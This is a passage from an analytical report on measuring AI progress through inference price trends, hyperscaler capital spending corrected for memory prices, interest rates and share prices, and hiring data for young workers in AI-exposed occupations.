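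The rate of price decline also depends on the test. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two models, the fitted price of matching GPT-4o fell at a rate of about 180-fold per year. One reason for the difference might be that developers tuned cheap models to the written tests.

By February 2026 Epoch AI had moved close to the MIT estimate. Its *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives "very roughly" 5 to 10 times a year, and warns that the earlier analysis left out reasoning models and was unusually exposed to leaked questions and tuning. It also includes an example of list prices misleading in the other direction. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, while in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The cost of reaching that score fell only threefold, so the list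 price per token must have nearly tripled.

List prices show a much slower decline than either group found. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) sorted models into price tiers using 62 milestone prices from 2020 to 2026. The price of an economy model halved every 1.10 years and that of a mid-tier model every 1.55 years, so prices fell by factors of about 1.9 and 1.6 a year. Flagship prices showed no usable trend, as an exponential curve explained only 3% of their variation.

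These rates are low partly because Du defines the tiers by price. A model that drops from $0.60 to $0.40 per million input tokens moves from the middle tier to the economy tier, so some of the steepest cuts disappear from the tier averages. Du's tier trends also do not account for the models in a tier getting better over time. OpenAI's list price per million input tokens was $5 for GPT-4o at its launch in May 2024 and $5 for its flagship GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, while the longest time horizon grew from minutes to many hours over the same period.

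### Scores bought with higher spending

Reaching a fixed score gets cheaper over time, while reaching the record score gets more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the best available model on their three benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year. Both trends can hold at once. If computation becomes ten times cheaper but the next gain in score takes a hundred times as much of it, the record costs ten times as much as before.

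The researchers also estimated that about half of the measured progress in scores on GPQA-Diamond was associated with higher prices. The best-value models gained 1.30 logits a year when the regression left out price, and 0.68 when it held price constant. A model starting at 50% would reach 79% after a year at the first rate and 66% at the second.

The share of progress that disappears when price is held constant depends on the comparison. The seven models that set a record on GPQA-Diamond gained 1.00 logits a year, and the price-adjusted trend is only a third below that. Adding price to the regression for those seven models changes nothing, but seven are too few to separate the effect of price from that of time. On the other two benchmarks, holding price constant removes much less of the progress, 15% on AIME and 19% on SWE-bench Verified.

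The same contrast appears when cost is capped. Among models under a fixed cost, progress on GPQA-Diamond has levelled off. On AIME, in one case, a model costing $0.10 matched what a $1.00 model had achieved three months earlier. An analyst with only the GPQA-Diamond results would conclude that much of the progress came from higher spending, while AIME suggests that much of it came from better models.

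A developer can spend less on training a model and more on each answer, or the reverse. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that cutting training computation by a factor of 10 requires about 25 times as much computation for each answer. This trade has limits, because models with more training reach higher scores at any budget. Even so, two models with equal scores can have very different costs, depending on where their developers chose to spend.

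Researchers disagree about how much the newest gains depend on expensive answers. The philosopher Toby Ord compared two charts that OpenAI published with its first reasoning model. Using 100 times more computation per answer raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. At those rates, matching the first gain would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Ord concludes that progress will come to rely on long answers, which a company pays for every time someone uses the model, whereas it pays for training once.

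In its reply, Epoch AI accepts that longer answers are often more efficient. But it doubts the figure of 10,000 because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the charts' horizontal axes, the slopes rest on a few points, and better training methods can steepen the curve. It also argues that the burden is temporary, because the cost of any given capability falls quickly after it first appears.

The same disagreement affects time horizons. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord objects that charts of growing time horizons leave out what the work costs. If the hourly cost of the best agents rises with their horizons, a model might be able to do a week's work long before anyone would pay for it. Epoch AI notes that Ord's comparison includes only models that were the best at their release, so it cannot show how much cheaper the same work became afterwards.

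A model's hourly cost should be the cost of each finished task divided by the time a person needs for that same task. Suppose a model has a time horizon of 2 hours, and it needs $40 to finish the hardest job it can do, which takes a person 8 hours. The job costs $5 per human hour. Dividing the $40 by the 2-hour horizon instead gives $20 per hour, four times the correct figure.

### Prices in 2026

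In the summer of 2026, the three largest AI companies cut or froze prices within weeks of each other. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* lists the changes in dollars per million input tokens.

| Model | Position | Earlier or planned price | Price in August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol | Flagship | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra | Middle | $2.50 | $2.00 |
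| OpenAI GPT-5.6 Luna | Cheapest | $1.00 | $0.20 |
| Google Gemini 3.6 Flash | Middle | $1.50 | $0.75 until the end of the year |
| Anthropic Claude Sonnet 5 | Introductory rate | $3.00 planned for September | $2.00, made permanent |

OpenAI's most expensive model went from costing 5 times as much as its cheapest to costing 25 times as much. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash at $0.75, the same price as its earlier Flash model, and both prices are due to double on 1 January 2027.

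None of these changes is direct evidence of better AI. OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80%, but the model stayed the same. OpenAI may have found a cheaper way to run it, or it may have accepted a thinner margin to keep customers from leaving for a rival. Google's planned increase will end an introductory rate, which is a temporary subsidy, and a price series that doesn't note this will make the increase look like a reversal of progress. Anthropic's cancelled increase suggests competition, although falling costs could also explain it.

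In November the average price, weighted by the tokens customers used, fell again, by 39% in one month. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) interprets the fall as a sign of sharper price competition. A weighted average can also drop without any price cut. Suppose customers use 50 units of a model that costs $4 per unit and 50 of one that costs $0.40, so the average is $2.20. The next month they use 47 units of the expensive model and 132 of the cheap one. Total use is up 79% and the average is down 39%, but neither price has changed. An analyst needs the prices of individual models to know whether prices fell or use shifted toward cheaper models.

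While this average fell, rents for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, rose in November, according to EconoTimes. The level of these rents is also uncertain. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a mid-October rent of $2.74 an hour for Nvidia's widely used H100 chip, based on an index of actual transactions at specialist cloud companies. The median advertised rate was $3.53, or 29% higher. A series that switched from one measure to the other would show a jump that didn't happen.

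Rents for computing power usually rise because demand is growing faster than supply, though more expensive memory chips can contribute. This scarcity raises the cost of serving a model without making the model worse. It may even be a sign that models are more capable, if customers want more computing power because the models have become more useful.

### Separating better techniques from margins and rents

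A simple identity helps to keep these causes apart:

price of a task = margin × rent per unit of computing × computing per task

The price of a task is the seller's margin times the rent per unit of computing times the amount of computing the task needs. The margin is the seller's price divided by its cost, so a margin of 1 means selling at cost. Only the amount of computing per task reflects better models and software. Suppose the price of reaching a given score falls sixfold in a year, while the margin shrinks from 2 to 1.25 and rents rise by 20%. The changes in margin and rent together multiply the price by 0.625 × 1.2 = 0.75, so computing per task must have fallen 4.5-fold. If the price and rent had changed by the same amounts but the margin had stayed constant, computing per task would have fallen 7.2-fold.

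The identity also shows a weakness in applying the MIT adjustment to later years. Gundlach and colleagues divide by a hardware gain because chips gave more computing per dollar each year. When chip rents rise, buyers don't get that gain, so dividing by it understates progress in algorithms. On the other hand, the researchers drop observations in which a model's price went up. That was reasonable for 2024 and 2025, when prices usually rose because a cheap host had stopped offering an old model, but it would hide real increases in a year when chips are scarce.

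Margins are harder to observe than rents. Open-weight models help because any company with suitable chips can run them and sell access. If one host charges far more than its costs, another can undercut it, so the lowest price should stay close to the cost of serving the model. On GPQA-Diamond, prices for open-weight models fell by a factor of 4.6 a year, almost as fast as the 5.3 for all models. On AIME the gap was larger, with a factor of 4.7 for open-weight models and 11.7 for all models. If shrinking margins explain the whole AIME gap, they account for a factor of about 2.5 a year, but the intervals overlap widely. Gundlach and colleagues point out that price cuts from competition stop once prices reach costs, while technical gains may continue.

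This method assumes that hosts neither sell at a loss nor charge extra for speed. The researchers agreed with a reader of their forum post that many hosts charge more for fast service, and they use the cheapest host for each model to reduce this error. If open-weight models are distilled from closed ones, their falling prices do not show how fast an independent developer could have made the same gain.

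Du tries to break down the fall in price directly and attributes nearly all of it to software and model design, and almost none to chips. But the software share is a residual, whatever remains after subtracting the measured inputs, so it also includes any fall in profit margins. Du's own data suggest that margins matter. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek offered its reasoning model R1 at $0.55 per million input tokens, while OpenAI charged $15 for o1. Du infers that the high price of reasoning reflected market power, since no company could profitably sell at $0.55 if reasoning were inherently expensive. DeepSeek's price is strong evidence that o1's margin was large, unless DeepSeek was selling below cost or had a much more efficient model.

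Du also dates the start of competition-driven price cuts to May 2024, when GPT-4o and a cheap DeepSeek model appeared. The test's p-value of 0.005 overstates the evidence for a break at that date, because Du searched for the date with the strongest break and then tested it as if it had been the only candidate.

Supply-side data offer a partial check that does not depend on margins. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore run about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Smaller models that reach the same score add a further gain, and the two gains together are roughly compatible with a threefold yearly gain from algorithms.

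### What prices say about the best models

The price of a given level of performance necessarily lags the frontier, because a model must reach a score before another can reach it more cheaply. The FrontierMath comparison took eight months to produce one reading, and Epoch AI's earlier method needed at least four successively cheaper models to estimate a trend. Open-weight models involve a similar wait. In October 2026, the best of them matched the cyber skills that closed models had shown six or seven months earlier. The MIT price data end in October 2025, so they miss more than a year of new models.

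Most of the biases in the 2024 and 2025 data make technical efficiency seem to have improved faster than it did. They come from shrinking margins, temporary discounts and small models tuned to tests. Epoch AI adds that heavily distilled models tend to be brittle, so a cheap model that matches an expensive one on a benchmark may do worse on real work. Rising chip rents have the opposite effect, and may have hidden part of the efficiency gain in late 2026.

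Price trends are most useful for estimating when an existing ability will become affordable. Epoch AI imagines that the first AI able to copy the web interface of a complex economic model does so for $50,000. The date when the job would cost $500 depends heavily on which price trend the analyst extends.

| Yearly fall in price | Source of the figure | Time from $50,000 to $500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
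| 50-fold | Epoch AI, median of the earlier trends | 1.2 years |
| 31-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, highest score band | 1.3 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI, upper end of the later estimate | 2.0 years |
| 5-fold | Epoch AI, lower end of the later estimate | 2.9 years |
| 3-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, algorithms alone | 4.2 years |
| 1.7-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, lowest score band | 8.7 years |

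The price of a frontier ability could plausibly fall at first at a rate near the top of the table, because prices have fallen fastest for high scores, but that rate is unlikely to last for the whole period. Epoch AI expects that a model below some size cannot be a strong general agent, however it is trained, and the earlier forum post found that the fastest declines had already begun to slow by mid-2025.

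Price trends are only indirect evidence about the frontier, because the price of reaching a fixed score can fall while the record score stays the same. They are still some evidence, because some of the techniques that make an old score cheaper also let a developer get more out of a large budget. The record score and its cost together are better evidence, but models that a company keeps for its own researchers have no price.

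## Correcting capital spending for prices and delays

Capital spending (capex) is an earlier indicator than a model's price, because it happens before the model exists. Capex is a company's spending on long-lived assets, which in AI are mostly data centres, chips and memory. Most of it comes from the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud computing services, and it is evidence of how much computing power (compute) AI developers will have later. Analysts using it have to allow for the time equipment takes to start working and for the sharp rise in memory prices, which absorbed much of the increase in spending in 2026.

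### From announcement to training

A company investing in AI first announces a project, then signs contracts, pays for buildings and equipment, switches on the chips, and assigns some of them to training.

Announcements can come years before any spending, and many announced projects are never built. SynMax, a company that tracks data-centre construction, reports that nearly 600 projects with more than 30 gigawatts of capacity were first announced as opening in 2026, but about 200 projects with 10 gigawatts now look likely to do so. Estimates of delay vary with what counts as a project. Gadget Review's *Half of Planned US Data Center Builds Face Delays or Cancellations* reports Sightline Climate's estimate that 30–50% of the US data centres planned for 2026 will miss their dates. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, objects that such reports treat unfounded announcements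 as real plans, though it confirms some delays and cancellations.

Signed commitments are firmer, but they can cover many years. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September, more than four and a half times what it plans to spend in 2026. In August, *Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory* (Shilov, 2026) put Google's share of the nearly $2 trillion at $811 billion.

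The delay between payment and working equipment depends on what the money buys. In a survey by Futurum Group (2026), 62% of buyers needed at least four months to get from buying a cluster of AI chips to its first production output, and only 6% took less than two. Large buildings take longer. Among the sites Epoch AI has tracked, the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power ranges from 1 to 3.6 years. Epoch AI assumes that fitting out the interior and installing racks and networks takes another 150 days after the roof is finished.

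About 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure goes to servers and networking, and 35% goes to data centres. Suppose that equipment is in use five months after Alphabet pays for it, and that spending on buildings is spread evenly over two years of construction, so the average wait is one year. The average dollar then adds to available compute after about seven and a half months, so capex for 2026 mostly indicates the compute available in early 2027. The two-year lead applies only to orders for new buildings.

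Only part of the working compute goes to the developers of the best models. Analysts count compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Of these, 16 million were working if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for five leading developers that add up to 6.1 million. Those five developers therefore used 38% of the working compute if installation takes three months, or 51% if it takes six.

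These developers also need compute to serve their customers. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between serving users and research in 2025. If the other four split theirs the same way, research and training used about a fifth of the world's working AI chips. In 2024, experiments used most of OpenAI's research compute, and the final training runs used the rest.

### What the 2026 totals include

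Fitzgerald compiles the spending plans that the four largest hyperscalers give investors.

| Company | Plan in January 2026 | Plan in October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | Over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | Over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

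The four spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* gives their totals as $251 billion in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025, so the October plans imply growth of about 75% in 2026. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) likewise describes 2026 spending as nearly three times the 2024 level.

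Other totals differ by tens of billions. FactSet (2026) expected more than $690 billion in the 2026 financial year from five companies, the four above and Oracle. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* projected $770 billion for the same five by extending the trend since GPT-4. Companies also define capex differently. Some include finance leases, which are long rentals that work much like buying on credit. A growth rate is meaningful only if both years use the same companies and the same definition.

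Some capital spending does not buy AI computing. Amazon's total includes its retail business. Its cloud division, AWS, accounted for 65% of the third-quarter total ($51.1 billion of $78.7 billion), and AWS also runs ordinary websites and databases. Some of Alphabet's data centres will last up to 40 years, while its servers last about six, so this year's buildings will also house future generations of chips.

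The totals also leave out compute that these companies rent. Meta owns 20% of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and it will lease them from 2028 and 2029. Its partners' 80% share of the cost is about $33 billion. Alphabet's long-term commitments include energy contracts, but electricity is a running cost and will not appear in capex. According to Epoch AI, the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so their accounts don't cover the other 29%.

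### From dollars to computing power

Three factors determine how much new compute a year's spending buys:

growth in AI compute = growth in spending × change in AI's share × change in computation per dollar

Each factor is the ratio of one year's value to the previous year's, and AI's share is the fraction of capex spent on AI chips. The left side is growth in the compute added during a year, because capex pays for additions to the stock of compute.

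The figures for 2025 show how the identity works. The hyperscalers' capex rose by a factor of 1.66. Epoch AI's chip sales data show worldwide spending on AI chips rising from about $120 billion in 2024 to $196 billion in 2025, a factor of 1.63 after inflation. Chip spending and capex grew about equally fast, so AI's share of capex barely changed. Chips bought in 2025 had 91% more computing power per dollar than those bought in 2024. Multiplying 1.63 by 1.91 gives 3.1, fairly close to Epoch AI's separate estimate that newly installed compute grew 2.7-fold.

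The 91% gain in computation per dollar in 2025 was unusually large. The average since 2023 has been 49% a year (90% interval 36–66%), and almost all of that growth came after mid-2024, as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced the H100. An analyst who applied the average to 2025 would have underestimated new compute by more than a fifth. Epoch AI also values Google's and Amazon's own chips at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, which makes those chips look like better value than an outside buyer would get.

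Official statistics cannot replace this calculation. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues argue in *Is Software Eating the World?* (2026) that no official price index captures the fall in the cost of AI capability. National accounts also tend to record a business's spending on cloud AI as a running cost, although part of the payment is in effect for the use of capital.

### The price correction

*Memory Prices Soar* (2026), a release from the market research firm TrendForce, projects that capex by major cloud companies will rise 98% in 2026. It estimates that 47% of this spending will go on DRAM (working memory) and NAND flash (storage). It also expects contract prices for server DRAM to rise by about 270%.

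If spending in 2025 is 100, spending in 2026 is 198, of which 93 is memory and 105 is everything else. Dividing the memory part by 3.7, the rise in memory prices, gives 25 at the old prices and a real total of 130. If memory prices rose only 2.5-fold on average, the memory part is 37 and the total is 142. Growth of 98% in dollars therefore corresponds to growth of 30–42% in equipment.

The 3.7 figure compares prices at the end of 2026 with prices at the end of 2025. Quarterly figures in Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026) compound to the same number, with most of the rise in the first half of 2026. The average 2026 price is about 3.05 times the price at the end of 2025. But prices also rose 64% in the second half of 2025, so the 2025 average was below its year-end level. If prices were flat in early 2025 and then rose steadily, the average 2026 price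 is about 4.1 times the 2025 average, and the real total falls slightly to 128.

Memory inside AI chips matters more. AI chips contain high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Evertiq's figures show no change in the price of the newest type, HBM4, from the second quarter of 2026 to the fourth. TrendForce cites HBM prices as one reason memory's share will rise in 2027, so the share evidently includes HBM. If a fifth of memory spending went to HBM at an unchanged price, the average price increase for all memory drops from 4.1-fold to about 2.5-fold. If half of it did, the average is 1.6-fold and the real total is 163.

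The calculation also assumes that all other prices stay flat. TrendForce warns that expensive memory gives Nvidia and other suppliers grounds to raise their own prices. A 10% rise in non-memory prices would lower the real total to between 121 and 133.

Memory's share of spending is also uncertain. Digital Today reports that SemiAnalysis puts it at about 30% in 2026, up from 8% in 2023 and 2024. The growth rate depends on which companies are counted: TrendForce's figure is 98%, while the four hyperscalers' own plans imply 75%. The table shows the real total for 2026 under each combination, with 2025 set to 100.

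| Growth in dollars | Memory's share | Total before correction | Memory prices × 3.7 | Memory prices × 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 98% (TrendForce) | 47% (TrendForce) | 198 | 130 | 142 |
| 98% (TrendForce) | 30% (SemiAnalysis) | 198 | 155 | 162 |
| 75% (company plans) | 47% (TrendForce) | 175 | 115 | 126 |
| 75% (company plans) | 30% (SemiAnalysis) | 175 | 137 | 144 |

TrendForce's forecast for 2027 gives a reason to doubt the higher share. TrendForce expects capex to rise another 50%, to 297 on this scale, with memory at 68%. Memory would then cost 202 and everything else 95, down from 105 in 2026, so companies would be cutting their spending on processors, networks and buildings in the middle of a construction boom. One explanation is that the share includes HBM that the clouds buy as part of finished AI chips, which would count some chip spending as memory spending.

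### Checking the result against chip sales

Epoch AI estimates chip sales from chipmakers' revenue and disclosures, not from the clouds' capex, so they provide a check. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Computation per dollar grew by a factor of 1.49. If AI's share stayed constant, real spending must have grown by a factor of 2.5/1.49 = 1.68, which puts 2026 at 168 on the scale above. The uncertainty in computation per dollar gives a range of 151 to 184.

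The uncorrected total of 198 is above that range, so the chip data support some correction for prices. TrendForce's memory share gives 130–142, which is too low unless AI's share of spending rose by 18–29% in a year. With SemiAnalysis's memory share and the same 98% growth, the total is 155–162, which fits without such a rise. The companies' own plans give lower totals in both cases, which would fit only with a larger shift towards AI.

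This check does not count memory prices twice, because the chip prices that Epoch AI uses leave out servers, networking and buildings, and most of the memory whose price soared is in the servers. Timing is a bigger problem. The figure of 2.5 is a trend over more than two years, and Epoch AI sees weak signs of a slowdown, which may only be a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not recorded sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026. Newer chips can also raise the figures quickly. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and the combined computing power of those shipments doubled because the newer chips were also more powerful.

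The correction affects how long the leading developers can keep expanding their compute so quickly. Compute for training the best models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, twice as fast as the computing power of new chips. This can continue only while leading developers take a growing share of the total. Epoch AI considers a scenario in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. They would use about 80% within five years. If the world total only doubled each year, which is roughly what real spending growth of 30–42% would eventually support, they would reach 80% in two years. After that, their compute could grow only slightly faster than the world total.

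### Spending as evidence of belief

Capex also shows what companies expect, and the uncorrected figure is better for this purpose. A company that keeps buying memory at nearly four times the old price must expect a good return from it. Revised plans are weaker evidence, because an increase may only cover higher prices. The midpoint of the four companies' plans rose by about 14% between January and October. A company that had planned to spend 14% of its budget on memory would need a 14% larger budget to buy the same equipment if memory prices doubled.

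A company can justify very large spending without firmly believing that AI will become very capable. Suppose it puts $100 billion into data centres. If AI transforms the economy, the capacity earns back $300 billion. If not, the company rents it out for $60 billion. The project breaks even when the chance of transformation is one in six. Competition lowers that threshold. If the company would lose $20 billion of existing business to a rival by staying out, the project breaks even at one in twelve.

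For several years the hyperscalers funded their capex mostly with their own cash, but this is changing. Epoch AI found that the five companies' cash capex grows about 70% a year and their operating cash flow about 23%, and that the two trend lines cross around the third quarter of 2026. In that quarter Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all spent more cash on capex than their businesses generated. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that Alphabet has raised $85 billion by selling shares and that Amazon has sold bonds. Outside investors are therefore sharing the risk, but buying shares and buying bonds reflect different beliefs. Shareholders gain if AI does spectacularly well, whereas bondholders only need the company to survive and repay the loan.

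In Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, analysts expect spending to rise from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then stay between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030. If computation per dollar kept improving by 49% a year, flat spending would buy 3.3 times as much new compute in 2030 as in 2027, compared with nearly 16 times as much if the current trend continued. The forecasters evidently do not expect AI to speed up economic growth enough for spending to keep doubling, though their figures for later years may simply carry the last near-term estimate forward.

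The spending might also be a bubble. S&P Global (2026) describes a cycle in which investment grows until the next project no longer earns more than it costs to finance, then falls while markets absorb the excess. Overinvestment would make capex weaker evidence that the companies' beliefs are sound, but it would affect estimates of future compute much less, because the chips would still work. S&P Global also reports that analysts expect the five hyperscalers to account for 52% of all S&P 500 capex by 2028, up from 30% in 2025, so the spending increasingly reflects the judgement of a few boards.

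Deals between suppliers and customers also make the evidence harder to interpret. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic and rent computing power to it. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer and the developer spends it on that company's cloud, the company reports strong demand even though no outside customer has paid anything. An analyst should ask how much of the demand for new data centres was funded by the companies building them.

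### Interest rates and share prices

Long-term interest rates avoid some of these problems, because they do not depend on which companies win. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish make this argument in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. In a standard model of saving, the real interest rate r, which is the rate after inflation, is

r = ρ + δ + γg

where ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, g is the growth of consumption, and γ measures how much people dislike uneven consumption over time. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to die. Both expectations push interest rates up. With γ = 1, expected growth that is 3 percentage points higher raises the rate by 3 points, and a 1% yearly risk of extinction adds another point. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish find that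 long-term real rates do tend to be higher where people expect faster growth. In early 2023 they concluded from low long-term rates that markets did not expect transformative AI, whether good or catastrophic, within 30 years.

Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tested the idea in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) by looking at US bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the model, this means investors lowered their growth forecasts or saw extreme outcomes as less likely.

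However, the reaction of yields to a release only measures how much it surprised investors. If they had expected an even better model, yields could fall even though everyone still believed in rapid progress. There are also few major releases, and other news moves bonds in the same weeks. Government borrowing, central banks and the hyperscalers' own demand for loans can all raise interest rates, so high rates are weak evidence that investors expect transformative AI. Low rates are better evidence that they don't, unless the investors who do expect it are too few, or can borrow too little, to move the bond market.

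Share prices are even harder to interpret. S&P Global notes that, relative to earnings, the rest of the S&P 500 looks historically more expensive than the hyperscalers, as the market waits for AI to raise profits. Bontadini and colleagues point out that valuations reflect beliefs about both how fast the cost of AI will fall and how much the wider economy will gain, and a single price can't be used to separate the two. Higher interest rates can also offset the effect of faster growth on share prices. Suppose a share will pay $1 next year, the payment grows 3% a year, and investors require a 7% return. The share is worth 1/(0.07 − 0.03) = $25. If AI raises both growth and the required return by 2 percentage points, as the formula above implies when γ = 1, the share is still worth $25.

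## Reading job postings and hiring

Share prices and bond yields each combine investors' views of the whole economy into one number. Hiring data are more specific because analysts can split them by employer, occupation and age. Analysts need to split the data this way because "AI hiring" can mean three different things.

| Signal | Example | What it is evidence of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hiring by AI developers | A company that trains models recruits 200 researchers | An input to AI progress |
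| Demand for AI skills | A hospital looks for someone to run its transcription software | Use of AI that already exists |
| Hiring in occupations that AI could do | An insurer takes on fewer junior claims handlers | An effect of AI on jobs |

A headline that AI jobs are up 30% could refer to either of the first two rows. Both measures can rise while hiring in exposed occupations falls.

### Adverts, payrolls and surveys

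Researchers usually start measuring demand for AI skills with keyword matching, a computer search of job adverts for terms such as "machine learning". Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini Maasoum used adverts for "AI integrators" to identify firms that were adopting generative AI. Their résumé and vacancy data covered 62 million workers at 285,000 firms, according to AI World. Junior hiring at the adopting firms slowed sharply from the first quarter of 2023, while senior employment kept growing. But the firms chose to adopt, so those already planning to hire fewer juniors may also have been the most eager to try AI.

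Payroll records count people who have a job, whether or not it was advertised. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payroll for over 26 million workers at US firms. Payrolls don't record whether a job involves AI, so researchers need a separate measure of exposure, meaning how much of an occupation's work AI could do. The paper's main measure comes from ratings, made with GPT-4, of how susceptible each occupation's tasks are to automation by a language model.

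Surveys ask firms or workers directly whether they use AI. Genre and Parpais report that a survey of some 7,000 firms by the Banque de France, the French central bank, found in early 2026 that two-thirds of French firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions. In Norway, which has the highest workplace use in Europe, 35% of workers used it in 2025. The two figures are not comparable because a firm with 500 employees can count as a user even if only ten of them use AI.

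Job adverts are the quickest of the three sources to collect and the easiest to misread. Some have no vacancy behind them. Generative AI may have made this worse, because it can lead employers to post more jobs they have little intention of filling, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention as a reason to prefer payroll data. A rising number of adverts per hire is a warning sign of this problem.

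Repeated adverts inflate the count as well. Analysts can remove exact copies, but slow searches also raise it. A firm that hires one person a month has one advert online at any time if each search takes a month, and two if each search takes two months. Counting only new adverts avoids this.

Keyword counts can also overstate growth in demand for AI skills when the keywords become fashionable. Suppose that 3% of adverts mentioned AI last year, and a check of a sample shows that 70% of those asked for AI skills. This year 6% mention AI, but only 40% of those ask for the skills. The share of adverts mentioning AI has doubled, while the share asking for AI skills has risen only from 2.1% to 2.4%. Keyword counts can later understate demand if AI skills become so ordinary that employers stop mentioning them, just as few office adverts now ask for experience with email.

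Coverage also differs between platforms. A job site that signs up a large hospital group will show a jump in nursing adverts even if demand for nurses hasn't changed. Following a fixed set of employers solves that problem but misses new firms. Any count of adverts will also miss some of the most valuable researchers, whom AI developers recruit without advertising.

Even clean data can mislead if the starting date is badly chosen. In April 2026, Canadian postings on the job site Indeed for occupations more exposed to generative AI were still weak compared with their pre-pandemic level. But Indeed Hiring Lab, the site's research group, finds that these postings have moved more like those in other fields since mid-2023. The data therefore seem to show an effect of AI when charted from 2019, but very little when charted from mid-2023.

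### Young workers in exposed occupations

The ADP study follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees each month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Since 0.89/1.10 is 0.81, young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups was about 19% lower than if it had grown as much as in the other three.

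Total employment among young workers fell by 1.9%, because growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the decline in more exposed ones. The 19% figure therefore does not mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. Older workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

The gap comes from fewer hires rather than more departures. Departures among young workers fell in both kinds of occupation, and by at least as much in the most exposed ones. The study also uses Anthropic's data on requests to its model Claude, which separates requests to do a whole task from requests for help with it. In the main version of the data, each standard deviation increase in the share of whole-task requests went with about 10% lower employment growth at ages 22 to 25. There was no such decline for requests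 for help, a difference that higher interest rates would not produce.

The headline number has changed partly because the method changed. Earlier versions adjusted for shocks to individual firms and gave 13% with data to July 2025 and 16% with data to September 2025. The simpler method used now gives 15% for July 2025. The gap therefore widened by four points in eleven months, not the six points you would get by comparing the headline numbers.

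In France, permanent hires of young people have also fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where generative AI can most easily do or assist with the work, according to *Generative AI*, a post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the Banque de France published in October 2026. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But total employment at firms that use AI intensively is not significantly different, because contract terminations have declined too.

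Canadian studies mostly point the other way. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, Statistics Canada, 2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. A second Statistics Canada study, from November 2026, found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. The Bank of Canada, however, finds that since 2019 unemployed people have had more difficulty finding work in highly exposed occupations than in others, while the rates at which people leave or lose jobs have stayed about equal. This matches the pattern in the American payrolls, though part of the change may predate ChatGPT.

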